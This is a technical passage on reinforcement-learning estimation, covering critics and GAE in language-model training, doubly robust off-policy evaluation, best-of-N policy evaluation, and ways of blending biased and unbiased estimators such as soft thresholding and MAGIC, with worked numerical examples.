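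In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had the critic generate a chain of reasoning before predicting a value. This made its predictions more accurate, and the resulting policies outperformed those trained with ordinary critics or no critic.

Venkatraman and colleagues also ran one experiment on the reasoning puzzles with the policy's λ slightly below 1. Rewards were clearly higher at λ = 0.999888 than at λ = 1, with both ordinary and privileged critics. They chose this value so that the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. At λ = 0.999 it would keep only 0.03%. Earlier studies often compared 1 with values such as 0.95, so they could not have found a benefit this close to 1. The result comes from two runs per setting on one family of tasks.

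### Untrained critics and interrupted episodes

A critic is least reliable at the start of training. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones from screenshots, using eight tasks that a phone user might do. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so returns lay between 0 and 1.

With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Training only the critic for the first 30 steps prevented this. Initialising the critic to predict 0.1 everywhere also prevented it, and made learning faster because the policy could improve from the first step.

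The bias formula shows why such a crude guess is safe. If the critic predicts 0.1 in every unfinished state and there is no discounting, every TD error is zero except the last, which is the final reward minus 0.1. GAE then gives each step an advantage of λ^(D−1) × (reward − 0.1), where D is the number of steps left. Successful attempts get positive advantages and failures get negative ones, although early steps get less credit. A random critic, by contrast, adds TD errors unrelated to success at every step.

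Beechey and colleagues also compared two ways of handling episodes cut short by a system crash. The textbook method replaces the missing rewards with the critic's value of the last state. The other method counts them as zero, and it gave faster learning and higher final success rates. Zero is biased too, since some interrupted attempts would have succeeded. But if crashes are equally likely after every action, this bias multiplies all the advantages in a state by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The bias could still discourage long attempts, which have more time to crash.

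### Removing the critic in classical control tasks

The case for critics looks stronger outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO on five standard control tasks with versions that replace its critic with simpler baselines, such as the average return of a batch or a running average of past returns. Each setting had 10 runs of one million steps. PPO used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, while the versions without a critic used full undiscounted returns.

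PPO was substantially better on four tasks, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The exception was CartPole, the short pole-balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that too many updates caused the decline, since they had not tuned PPO for this task.

PPO differed from the other methods in more than its baseline. It updated its policy after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, or about 980 times per run. The others waited for complete episodes, which last 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, so they made only 125 updates there. Discounting also mattered, because no version without a critic learned HalfCheetah with γ = 1, but the group-based version made progress with γ = 0.9. The group averages were also weaker baselines than those in language-model training, because they mixed episodes with different starting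 states.

In a separate test that kept the critic, de Oliveira and colleagues compared 128-step segments with complete episodes. Bootstrapping was essential on HalfCheetah and helpful on Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum, but it seemed to hurt on CartPole. It helps on long tasks partly because the agent can learn before an episode ends.

### How much bias to accept

The 1,000-token example shows roughly when bootstrapping helps. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9975 reduces the variance from 0.25 to about 0.05. When n answers all involve the same choice of first token, this lowers the mean squared error as long as the bias is smaller than √(0.2/n). That limit is 0.014 for 1,000 answers and 0.0014 for 100,000, so an agent that collects more data per update should accept less bias.

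In real training, the data covers many states, and unrelated errors in the critic's estimates partly cancel. A systematic error, such as overrating every unfinished answer, pushes the policy in the same direction at every update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias "more pernicious" than variance because, even with unlimited samples, it can prevent convergence or lead to a policy that small changes would still improve.

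The experiments support moderate bootstrapping when rewards are frequent, as in robot control. When the only reward comes at the end, λ = 1 is the safer starting point because the critic's quality then doesn't affect the expected gradient. The results with λ = 0.999888 and with length-adaptive GAE suggest that a little bootstrapping can speed up learning once the critic is reasonably accurate. Both settings keep a noticeable weight on the final reward at every token, and neither has been proven to converge to a good policy.

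Measuring explained variance against final rewards is a sensible check before lowering λ, but it doesn't detect the error in the editing example. A critic that is 0.1 too high in every unfinished state has the same explained variance as an exact one, because adding a constant to the predictions doesn't change the variance of the errors. Comparing the average prediction with the average return would show this bias.

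## Doubly robust estimates of a policy's value from old data

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. The doubly robust estimator combines importance weighting with learned values, using the values as a control variate at every step. This extends the correction for actions A and B to a whole sequence of decisions.

### The recursion

Step-wise importance weighting multiplies each reward by the weights of all steps up to it. Jiang and Li noticed that an analyst can compute this estimate backwards. If Wₜ is the weighted estimate from step t to the end, and wₜ is the importance weight of step t alone, then

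Wₜ = wₜ × (rₜ + γWₜ₊₁).

Each step now looks like a single decision. The agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives a noisy payout of rₜ + γWₜ₊₁, which averages Q(sₜ, aₜ). The correction for a single decision therefore works at every step:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions, and D is zero after the last step. The doubly robust estimate for one run is D₁, and the analyst averages it over all runs.

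The estimate can be shown to be unbiased by working backwards from the last step. If Dₜ₊₁ equals V(sₜ₊₁) on average, then the term in brackets equals Q − Q̂ on average for the action in the data. Multiplying by the weight turns an average over the behaviour policy's actions into one over the target policy's actions. That average is V − V̂. Adding V̂ gives V, so errors in Q̂ cancel. This requires the analyst to choose the target policy and fit Q̂ on other runs, or to cross-fit Q̂.

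Writing out the recursion gives

V̂(s₁) + Σₜ γ^(t−1) × w₁w₂⋯wₜ × (rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

The bracketed term is a TD error with Q̂ in place of V̂ for the current step. Generalized advantage estimation gives later TD errors less weight to reduce noise, but this introduces bias from the critic's errors. The doubly robust estimator gives every TD error its full importance weight, so it stays unbiased but can be very noisy.

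### The noise that a perfect value function leaves

Jiang and Li derived the variance exactly. With Δ = Q̂ − Q for the error in the learned value, the variance of Dₜ given everything before step t is

Var(V(sₜ)) + E[Var(wₜΔ | sₜ)] + E[wₜ² Var(rₜ)] + γ² E[wₜ² Var(Dₜ₊₁)].

Var(V(sₜ)) comes from randomness in the state, and the term with Δ comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of action. Var(rₜ) is the noise in the reward, and Var(Dₜ₊₁) carries over the noise from all later steps.

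Only the term with Δ depends on the learned values. If Q̂ is exact, that term is zero at every step, but the noise in rewards and transitions remains, and the squared weights of the earlier steps still magnify it.

The choice between A and B shows how much this matters. As before, the target policy always plays B, the behaviour policy plays B one time in ten, and B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The table gives the variance per run when the agent makes this choice several times in a row.

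| Decisions | No learned value | Learned value of 0.5 per decision | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.64 | 2.49 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 71.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 749 | 280 | 266 |
| 6 | 755,537 | 280,246 | 266,666 |

With six decisions, even exact values remove only 65% of the variance. The remaining standard deviation is 516, while the true value is 3.6. If B always gave a reward of exactly 0.6, exact values would reduce the variance to zero for a sequence of any length.

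A better estimator can't remove this noise without further assumptions. Jiang and Li computed the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have, for tasks in which every distinct history counts as a separate state. The doubly robust estimator attains this bound when its Q is exact.

The bound is lower if different histories can lead to the same state. In the example, earlier choices have no effect on later payouts. An analyst who knows this can multiply each reward by only its own step's weight, which gives a variance of 6 × 5.64 = 33.84 over six decisions, even with no learned value.

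### Two meanings of "doubly robust"

Jiang and Li assume that the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. The estimate is then unbiased even if the learned value is wrong, and a good learned value only makes the estimate more precise.

The name comes from statistics, where analysts often have to estimate those probabilities too. The estimate is then consistent (it converges to the truth as the data grows) if either the probabilities or the values are right, but it may not be if both are wrong.

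The bias when both are wrong has a simple form. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, show that for a single decision it is the average, over the target policy's actions, of

(Q̂ − Q) × (1 − true probability / estimated probability).

Suppose an analyst believes that the behaviour policy played B 20% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. If the learned value of B is 0.5 and the true value is 0.6, the doubly robust estimate has a bias of (−0.1) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.05. The plug-in estimate has a bias of −0.1, and weighting alone has a bias of −0.3, because using a weight of 5 instead of 10 halves the estimate.

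When the probabilities are unknown, the method's main advantage is that its bias depends on the product of two errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than the standard error, so even models whose errors shrink slowly can give valid confidence intervals.

But the error in the probability is relative and can exceed 1 in size. If the true probability were 10% and the analyst estimated 2%, the weight would be 50 and the bias would be (−0.1) × (1 − 5) = 0.4, four times the size of the plug-in bias.

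Over several steps, the ratios of true to estimated probability multiply. If the analyst puts B's probability at 5% in all six decisions, the doubly robust estimate averages 15.6, although no run can earn more than 6. The true value is 3.6, and the plug-in estimate is 3.0. In long tasks, being doubly robust in the second sense therefore offers little protection unless the estimated probabilities are very accurate.

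### The 2016 benchmarks

Jiang and Li tested the estimator on three tasks with known behaviour policies. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The behaviour policy chose among three actions at random, and the target policies were mixtures of this random policy and one learned from 2,000 separate runs. Jiang and Li split 5,000 evaluation runs between fitting Q̂ and computing the correction, and repeated the experiment more than 4,000 times.

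For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimator with a suitable split had a lower error than importance weighting using all 5,000 runs, with or without dividing by the total weight. Even with a crude guess for Q̂ that depended only on the number of steps left, the doubly robust estimator was usually more accurate than importance weighting.

The second task was sailing across a 10 × 10 grid in changing wind, with 2,500 runs for evaluation. The estimator that divides by the total weight did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies. For a third, the doubly robust estimator was clearly better than all the others, including the plug-in estimate.

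These tests were fairly easy. A Mountain Car run normally takes about 400 steps, which Jiang and Li considered too long for importance weighting, so they made each action last four steps and limited runs to 100. In both tasks, they also clipped estimates that fell outside the possible range of values, which can introduce some bias.

The third task used a simulator fitted to records of mailings to potential charity donors, with 12 actions and 3,754 runs of 22 steps. Jiang and Li tried a variant that also removes the noise from transitions, by comparing the value of the next state with the value expected beforehand. The variant needs the true transition probabilities, and using a model's instead adds a bias at most proportional to the model's largest error. It was the best estimator for every target policy, but the task suited it because the transition model was almost perfect and only the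 reward model was poor.

### Choosing a safer policy

An organisation that has one policy in use may want to replace it only if the data show that another is better. Jiang and Li compared candidates by a lower confidence bound,

estimated value − C × standard error,

and kept the current policy if no candidate's bound exceeded its value. A larger C demands stronger evidence. The doubly robust estimator has a practical advantage here, because the runs that produced the candidates can also be used to fit Q̂. Only the runs for the correction must be separate.

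The Mountain Car experiment used 40 candidate policies, generated from four ways of splitting the data and ten mixtures with the random policy. Policies chosen with doubly robust estimates improved on the random policy much more than those chosen with importance weighting. The importance-weighted estimates were so noisy for policies unlike the current one that their lower bounds were almost never high enough to pass.

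Most candidates in this test were good, so less caution gave better results, and both methods did best with C = 0. To check whether the methods took too much risk, Jiang and Li repeated the test with candidates trained to minimise the reward. Lower values of C then led to more harmful choices. With 5,000 runs and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance weighting.

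### Fitting the values to reduce variance

Analysts usually fit Q̂ to predict returns as accurately as possible. Farajtabar and colleagues instead fit it to minimise the variance of the doubly robust estimate, and call the result the more robust doubly robust estimator, or MRDR.

For a single decision and a target policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the variance caused by an error in Q̂ is

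(1 − p)/p × (Q̂ − Q)²,

where p is the behaviour policy's probability of that action. For B, p is 0.1, which gives the factor of 9 in the earlier example. Only a fraction p of the records show the action, so the fit must divide by p once more and weight each squared error by (1 − p)/p².

This makes rare actions count for much more. A record with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 90 and one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, a ratio of 45. An ordinary fit that corrects for the target policy uses weights of 1/p, a ratio of only 5. The difference matters when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights then determine where its errors occur. Like the ordinary estimator, MRDR is unbiased only if the analyst knows the behaviour policy. It also needs a new fit for every target policy.

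Farajtabar and colleagues compared the methods on five sequential tasks. ModelWin and ModelFail are tiny artificial tasks, and Cart Pole is the pole-balancing task. The table gives each method's root mean squared error with the largest number of evaluation runs.

| Task | Runs | Plug-in | Step-wise or whole-run weighting | Doubly robust | MRDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFail | 512 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
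| ModelWin | 512 | 0.062 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.668 |
| 4 × 4 maze | 2,048 | 1.776 | 0.897 | 0.393 | 0.313 |
| Mountain Car | 2,048 | 10.92 | 2.51 | 2.76 | 2.17 |
| Cart Pole | 512 | 3.80 | 0.310 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

MRDR reduced the doubly robust estimator's error by 7% to 26%. The effect of the correction itself varied much more. It cut weighting's error by more than half in the maze and almost three quarters in Cart Pole, but increased it in ModelWin and Mountain Car. In ModelWin, which favours the plug-in method, the plug-in estimate was more than ten times as accurate as MRDR.

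### Weighting states instead of histories

For tasks that run for hundreds of steps or have no fixed end, the products of weights are too noisy to use, even with good learned values. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) builds on a method that replaces the product with a density ratio, which is the share of time the target policy spends in a state divided by the share of time the behaviour policy spends there. Each reward is then multiplied by only the ratio for its state and the weight of its action, as in the calculation that gave 33.84.

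Nobody knows the density ratio, so it has to be learned, and errors in it bias the estimate. Tang and colleagues correct for this with a learned value function. Up to a scaling factor, their estimate is the average learned value of the starting states plus a weighted average of the errors

action weight × (reward + γ × value of next state) − value of current state.

With unlimited data, the bias is the average over states of the density ratio's error times the learned value's Bellman residual. This residual is the amount by which V̂(s) differs from the expected reward plus the discounted learned value of the next state. The bias is zero if either the density ratio or the learned value is exact.

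This estimator has a weaker guarantee than Jiang and Li's. Their weights are known exactly, so their estimate is unbiased for any learned value, whereas here both parts are learned and both may be wrong. The correction can also increase the variance. In the example of six decisions between A and B, it would raise the variance from 33.84 to about 309, even with the exact density ratio and exact values. The action's weight multiplies the entire value of the next state but not the value subtracted for the current state, so much of the noise does not cancel.

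Tang and colleagues tested the method on a taxi task with 2,000 states, a puck that has to climb a hill, and an inverted pendulum, with runs of 600 to 1,000 steps. In all three, the method had much less bias than either the learned values or the density ratio alone, and a lower mean squared error. In the taxi task, the method became as accurate as an estimate from running the target policy. In the puck task, the error of an older doubly robust estimator, which uses products of weights, grew with the length of the runs.

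### From evaluation to policy gradients

Estimating a policy gradient is also a form of off-policy evaluation, because it uses data from the current policy to evaluate a slightly different one. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2019) shows that differentiating an off-policy estimator gives a policy-gradient estimator.

For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate for a changed policy π′ is

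Σₐ π′(a) Q̂(a) + (π′(a)/π(a)) × (r − Q̂(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions, and the a in the correction is the action taken. Differentiating with respect to the parameters of π′, and then setting π′ equal to π, gives

∇Σₐ π(a) Q̂(a) + (r − Q̂(a)) ∇log π(a).

This is the gradient with an action-dependent baseline. Without a learned value, the same steps give REINFORCE.

Over many steps, the derivative of a product of weights is a sum of scores. The score at step t multiplies the return minus Q̂(sₜ, aₜ), as before, plus the discounted V̂ − Q̂ for every later step. These later terms remove noise from the random choice of later actions. If the agent took an action worth 2 more than the policy's average, adding V̂ − Q̂ subtracts that 2 from the credit given to earlier actions.

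Cheng and colleagues had already derived this estimator as a trajectory-wise control variate. They wanted to reduce the noise from the rest of the trajectory, which the Mirage study had measured and which an ordinary action-dependent baseline leaves in place. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions, they prove that the bounds on the action and trajectory parts of the variance grow as that noise shrinks, while the bound on the state part does not. When an agent has nearly settled on its behaviour, its gradient is therefore still noisy after the baseline removes the action part.

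Huang and Jiang obtain the trajectory-wise estimator as the special case where Q̂ stays fixed while the policy changes. The true Q changes with the policy because it depends on what the policy does later. Letting Q̂ depend on the policy's parameters adds the term −∇Q̂ to the estimate. If both Q̂ and its gradient are exact and the environment is deterministic, the variance is zero. An ordinary critic does not supply this gradient, so the extra variance reduction requires additional information, such as a model of the environment.

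The same derivation shows why the actor-critic gradient is biased. Huang and Jiang get this gradient by replacing each observed reward with a learned value minus the discounted learned value one step later, which leaves no observed rewards to correct errors in the learned values.

### Actions with little or no data

Like plain importance weighting, the doubly robust estimator needs data on every action the target policy might take. If the behaviour policy never plays B, the data contain no records of B to correct its learned value. The doubly robust estimate is then the plug-in estimate of 0.5, and more data will not change it.

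Very rare actions cause nearly the same problem, even though the proof still holds. Suppose the behaviour policy plays B one time in a thousand, and the analyst has 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains B, in which case the estimate is exactly 0.5 and its estimated standard error is zero. If exactly one record contains B, the estimate is 1.0 or 0.0, depending on the payout. The estimates average 0.6 over all possible datasets, but no ordinary confidence interval describes them well.

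In such cases the weights are heavy-tailed, so a few very large ones make up most of the total. Estimators such as MAGIC and SWITCH then rely partly on the plug-in estimate, which lowers variance but adds some bias.

### The winner's curse

Unbiased scores can also be misleading when an analyst evaluates many policies and reports the best score, because the highest score is likely to be too high by chance. If 40 policies are equally good and their unbiased scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is too high by 0.22 on average.

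*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) traces the problem to auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse. It is worse with modern machine learning, because an algorithm that tailors actions to individuals in effect searches a huge number of policies.

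The usual remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. This keeps the selection from biasing the final estimate, but it doesn't improve the choice. The chosen policy may be no better than the old one, or too different from it for the held-out data to show a significant improvement.

Bastani and colleagues therefore take the later test into account when choosing the policy. They look for policies with the best trade-off between the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. For one treatment and a control, they show how to find all such policies. Starting from the old policy, the analyst shifts each person's chance of treatment in proportion to the treatment's effect on that person, divided by the variance of its estimate. The z-score is highest when someone's chance first reaches zero or one.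 Any further shift raises the expected improvement but lowers the z-score.

For example, suppose a trial treats half of its participants at random, and treatment moves the average outcome from −1 to +1 in two equally large groups. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in the noisy group and 0.1 in the predictable group. Treating everyone gives the largest improvement. The policy with the highest z-score treats everyone in the predictable group but only 50.5% of the noisy group. Its improvement is just over half as large, but its z-score is about five times as high.

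This result assumes that the analyst knows the averages and variances. In practice, a model has to estimate them from the training data, so a poor model can still lead to a poor policy. Bastani and colleagues derive the trade-off for importance weighting and note that a doubly robust correction would fit the same framework.

### Judging best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes N answers, and a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, picks the one with the highest score. This method also has a winner's curse, because a larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates.

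*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. As N grew, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy could peak and then fall.

Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the accuracy of best-of-N from logged data with one graded answer per prompt. The standard doubly robust formula needs the probability of each answer, which a commercial model's interface often doesn't provide, so they use the answer's rank instead. If u is the share of the model's answers that score lower, and no single answer is likely to appear twice, the importance weight is N × u^(N−1). The analyst can estimate u by drawing more answers from the model and scoring them, without grading them.

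Large N is also hard to evaluate because the formula then gives most graded answers almost no weight, so only a few provide information about the policy. With N = 8, the median answer has a weight of 0.06 and the best possible answer has a weight of 8. With N = 256, the median answer has a weight of practically zero, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, and the best possible answer has a weight of 256.

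The table gives the bias and the nominal 95% intervals from a simulation in which the reward predictions were deliberately wrong.

| N | Estimator | Size of bias | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Importance weighting | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Importance weighting | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
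| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The plug-in intervals were extremely narrow and never contained the true value. At N = 8, the correction halved the width of the weighted interval. At N = 256, the wrong predictions made the doubly robust interval wider than the weighted one, but its coverage was closer to 95%. On GSM8K, where the predictions were more useful, the weighted intervals at N = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones.

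Schweisthal and colleagues choose N using lower bounds on the improvement over a single answer, because choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy would bring back the winner's curse. The bounds hold for all candidate values of N at once. They pick the N with the highest bound, or a single answer if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance of choosing an N that makes the model worse is at most the chosen error rate, such as 5%.

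Jiang and Li's rule for safe improvement lacked this protection, because each of its 40 bounds accounted only for the error in one policy's estimate. If 40 candidates were exactly as good as the current policy, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 87% of the time. In practice the candidates' errors are correlated, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

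On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues tested their rule with a 4-billion-parameter model and an often misleading reward model. The rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest doubly robust estimate. Both did much better than picking the highest plug-in estimate or always using N = 256.

### Estimating the best achievable value

An organisation may also want to know the best any policy could achieve before it has found a good one. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) constructs a confidence interval for the highest achievable long-run average reward, using data from a policy that may be far from optimal.

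The optimal value is difficult to estimate because it depends on a maximum over actions. Suppose two actions are equally good and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard error of 0.1. The larger estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. With 100 times as much data, the bias and the standard error both fall by a factor of ten, so the bias is still more than half a standard error and an ordinary confidence interval remains off-centre.

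Lu and colleagues replace the maximum with a softmax average, which gives better actions more weight but changes smoothly when the estimates change. They do this inside the equation that defines the values, so the same smoothed policy determines both the actions and the value of later states. The error from smoothing is at most a constant times e^(−βΓ), where β controls how closely the softmax follows the maximum, and Γ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one.

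The estimate then averages terms of the form

J + λ(s, a) × (reward − J + V(s′) − Q(s, a)),

where J is the learned average reward, s′ is the next state and V is the softmax average of Q. As in the doubly robust estimator, a learned value is corrected by a weighted error from the data. Lu and colleagues choose the weight λ so that small mistakes in J, Q or λ have no first-order effect. What remains are products and squares of those mistakes, some of them multiplied by β. A larger β therefore reduces the smoothing error but requires more accurate learned values.

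The interval is valid in large samples if these remaining errors shrink faster than the standard error. The theory covers finite numbers of states and actions, and the data must include every action in every state. The analyst need not have found a nearly optimal policy. Lu and colleagues applied the method to repositioning shared bicycles and to tool use by AI agents. In both settings, comparing the interval with the current policy's value can show how much that policy could still improve.

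## Weighted averages of an unbiased and a biased estimate

The doubly robust estimator applies its full correction to the learned value, however noisy that correction is. Applying only part of the correction can often lower the mean squared error. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plug-in estimate. The average is biased, but its lower variance can more than make up for the bias.

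### The best weight when the bias is known

Suppose the unbiased estimate has variance v, and the learned value has bias b and negligible variance. With weight w on the unbiased estimate, the mean squared error is

w²v + (1 − w)²b².

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Their sum is smallest at

w = b²/(b² + v),

where it equals b²v/(b² + v). This is lower than the error of either estimate alone, and half as large when the two errors are equal. *V0.5* (2026) derives the same weight for combining a value model's prediction with the results of a few sampled answers.

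In the choice between A and B, the learned value has a bias of −0.1 and the corrected estimate has a variance of 2.49 per sample.

| Samples | Error, corrected | Error, plug-in | Best weight on corrected | Error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.249 | 0.0100 | 0.04 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.0249 | 0.0100 | 0.29 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 0.00249 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 0.000249 | 0.0100 | 0.98 | 0.000243 |

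Blending helps most when the two errors are similar in size. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower error than the plug-in estimate.

If the biased estimate also varies, or the two estimates share data, the formula needs their variances and covariance. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the best weight on the biased estimate as

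(variance of unbiased − covariance) / (b² + variance of unbiased + variance of biased − 2 × covariance).

### Estimating the bias from the same data

An analyst rarely knows the bias b. The obvious way to estimate it is to take the difference between the two estimates, but in the example with 100 samples, that difference has a standard error of 0.158, which is larger than the bias. Oberst and colleagues point out that when the two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the original quantity.

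The analyst could still replace b² in the formula with the squared difference. Under a normal approximation, this gives an error of about 0.015 in the example. That is lower than the corrected estimate's 0.0249, but twice the error with the ideal weight and higher than the plug-in estimate's error.

When the learned value has negligible variance, this rule has lower error than the unbiased estimate as long as the bias is below about 1.5 standard errors. Its error is up to 25% higher than the unbiased estimate's when the bias is around 2.7 standard errors. When the bias is much larger, the two estimates clearly differ, and the rule puts almost all the weight on the unbiased one. Oberst and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated several published methods, which did worst when the bias was large enough to do harm but small enough to be hard to detect.

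For a single quantity with normally distributed errors, no estimator, including any blend of the two estimates, has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased one at every possible bias. This is because the biased estimate could be an arbitrary constant, which carries no information about the target.

### Testing for bias and soft thresholding

*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) therefore looks for a method whose error is never far from the best achievable. The benchmark is an oracle, a hypothetical analyst who knows a bound B on the size of the bias but not its sign. The oracle uses the estimator with the lowest worst-case error over all biases between −B and B. This estimator is close to a weighted average that gives more weight to the unbiased estimate as B grows. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026)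 applies the same idea to economic forecasting models, and describes the resulting estimate as the biased estimate minus an estimate of its bias that takes the bound into account.

A method that does not use B has a higher worst-case error than the oracle for at least some values of B. Armstrong and colleagues judge such a method by the largest percentage, over all values of B, by which its worst-case error exceeds the oracle's. They call this excess "adaptation regret", which is unrelated to the regret of an online algorithm.

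Their main example is the effect of newspapers on turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. A standard regression estimates that one more newspaper raises turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This estimate can be biased if the effect differs between places and years, because the regression gives some of those effects negative weight. A more robust method gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14.

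Many researchers would test for bias first and then choose one estimate. The two estimates differ by about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the test would not reject the hypothesis of no bias, and they would keep 0.26.

Soft thresholding treats the gap between the two estimates as noise up to a cutoff and as bias beyond it. For this ratio of variances, the best cutoff is 0.64 standard errors of the gap. If the gap is smaller than the cutoff, the method uses the biased estimate. Otherwise it moves the unbiased estimate towards the biased one by the cutoff, which here gives about 0.36. The table shows each method's largest excess error, in percent.

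| Method | Estimate | Excess over the oracle | Excess over the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased estimate | 0.26 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Unbiased estimate | 0.43 | 145% | 0% |
| Test, then choose | 0.26 | 134% | 87% |
| Weight from the squared gap | 0.38 | 68% | 15% |
| Soft thresholding | 0.36 | 46% | 25% |
| Best possible for the oracle criterion | 0.36 | 44% | 39% |

Armstrong and colleagues report that the test's error exceeds the oracle's by 118% when the bias is moderate, at about 1.96 standard errors of the gap between the two estimates. The test fails to detect a bias of that size about half the time, and the final estimate then includes all of it. Soft thresholding never moves more than 0.64 standard errors from the unbiased estimate, so even a very large bias can add only limited error. It also has about 40% less error than the unbiased estimate when there is no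 bias.

These figures apply when the biased estimate has 41% of the unbiased one's variance. A learned value often has far less. If it had only 2%, an approximate formula in the paper would give a cutoff of about 1.4, and soft thresholding's worst-case error would be almost three times that of the unbiased estimate. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping the worst-case error, for example at 50% above the unbiased estimate's. They find that this still gives large improvements when the bias is small.

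### Partial returns and MAGIC

A sequence of decisions offers more ways to blend the two estimates, because an analyst can correct the early steps with data and use the learned value for the later ones. Correcting more steps lowers the bias but quickly raises the variance.

The table gives the errors for 1,000 runs of the six decisions between A and B, again with a learned value of 0.5 for each decision.

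| Steps corrected | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0 | 280 | 280 |

Correcting two steps is best here, but the analyst would not know this in advance. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduces MAGIC, an estimator that averages such partial returns and computes their weights from the data. Generalized advantage estimation also averages over horizons, but a fixed λ determines its weights.

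MAGIC divides the importance weights at each step by their total. It then gives the partial returns nonnegative weights x that add up to 1 and minimise

xᵀ(Ω + bbᵀ)x,

where Ω contains the estimated variances and covariances of the partial returns, and b contains their estimated biases. The expression is the estimated variance of the blend plus its squared bias.

To estimate the biases, Thomas and Brunskill build a confidence interval around the fully corrected estimate. The estimated bias of a partial return is its distance from this interval, or zero if the return lies inside it. Their formula uses a 50% interval, though their text describes it as 10%. They deliberately underestimate the bias when data are scarce, because variance then tends to cause most of the error. The interval shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that MAGIC converges to the true value if the importance weights are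 bounded and the fully corrected estimate is among the candidates.

MAGIC was tested on small artificial tasks. In ModelFail, the learned model converged to the wrong answer, while the fully corrected estimate kept improving. In ModelWin, the model quickly became accurate and beat the corrected estimate. MAGIC stayed close to the better of the two estimates in both tasks. In a third task, the model was wrong about the early steps and right about the later ones, and MAGIC beat both estimates. A version without the partial returns, which could mix only the model's estimate and the fully corrected one, did much worse.

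The bias estimate can be too low. Suppose the corrected estimate for a single choice between A and B is 0.6 with 100 samples. The 50% interval, about 0.49 to 0.71, contains the plug-in estimate of 0.5, so the estimated bias is zero and the rule puts all the weight on the plug-in estimate.

### SWITCH and capped weights

In *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) also found that MAGIC's tuning often reverted to the model in their tests. They studied single decisions and proposed an estimator called SWITCH, which uses observed rewards for actions whose importance weight is below a threshold and learned values for all others.

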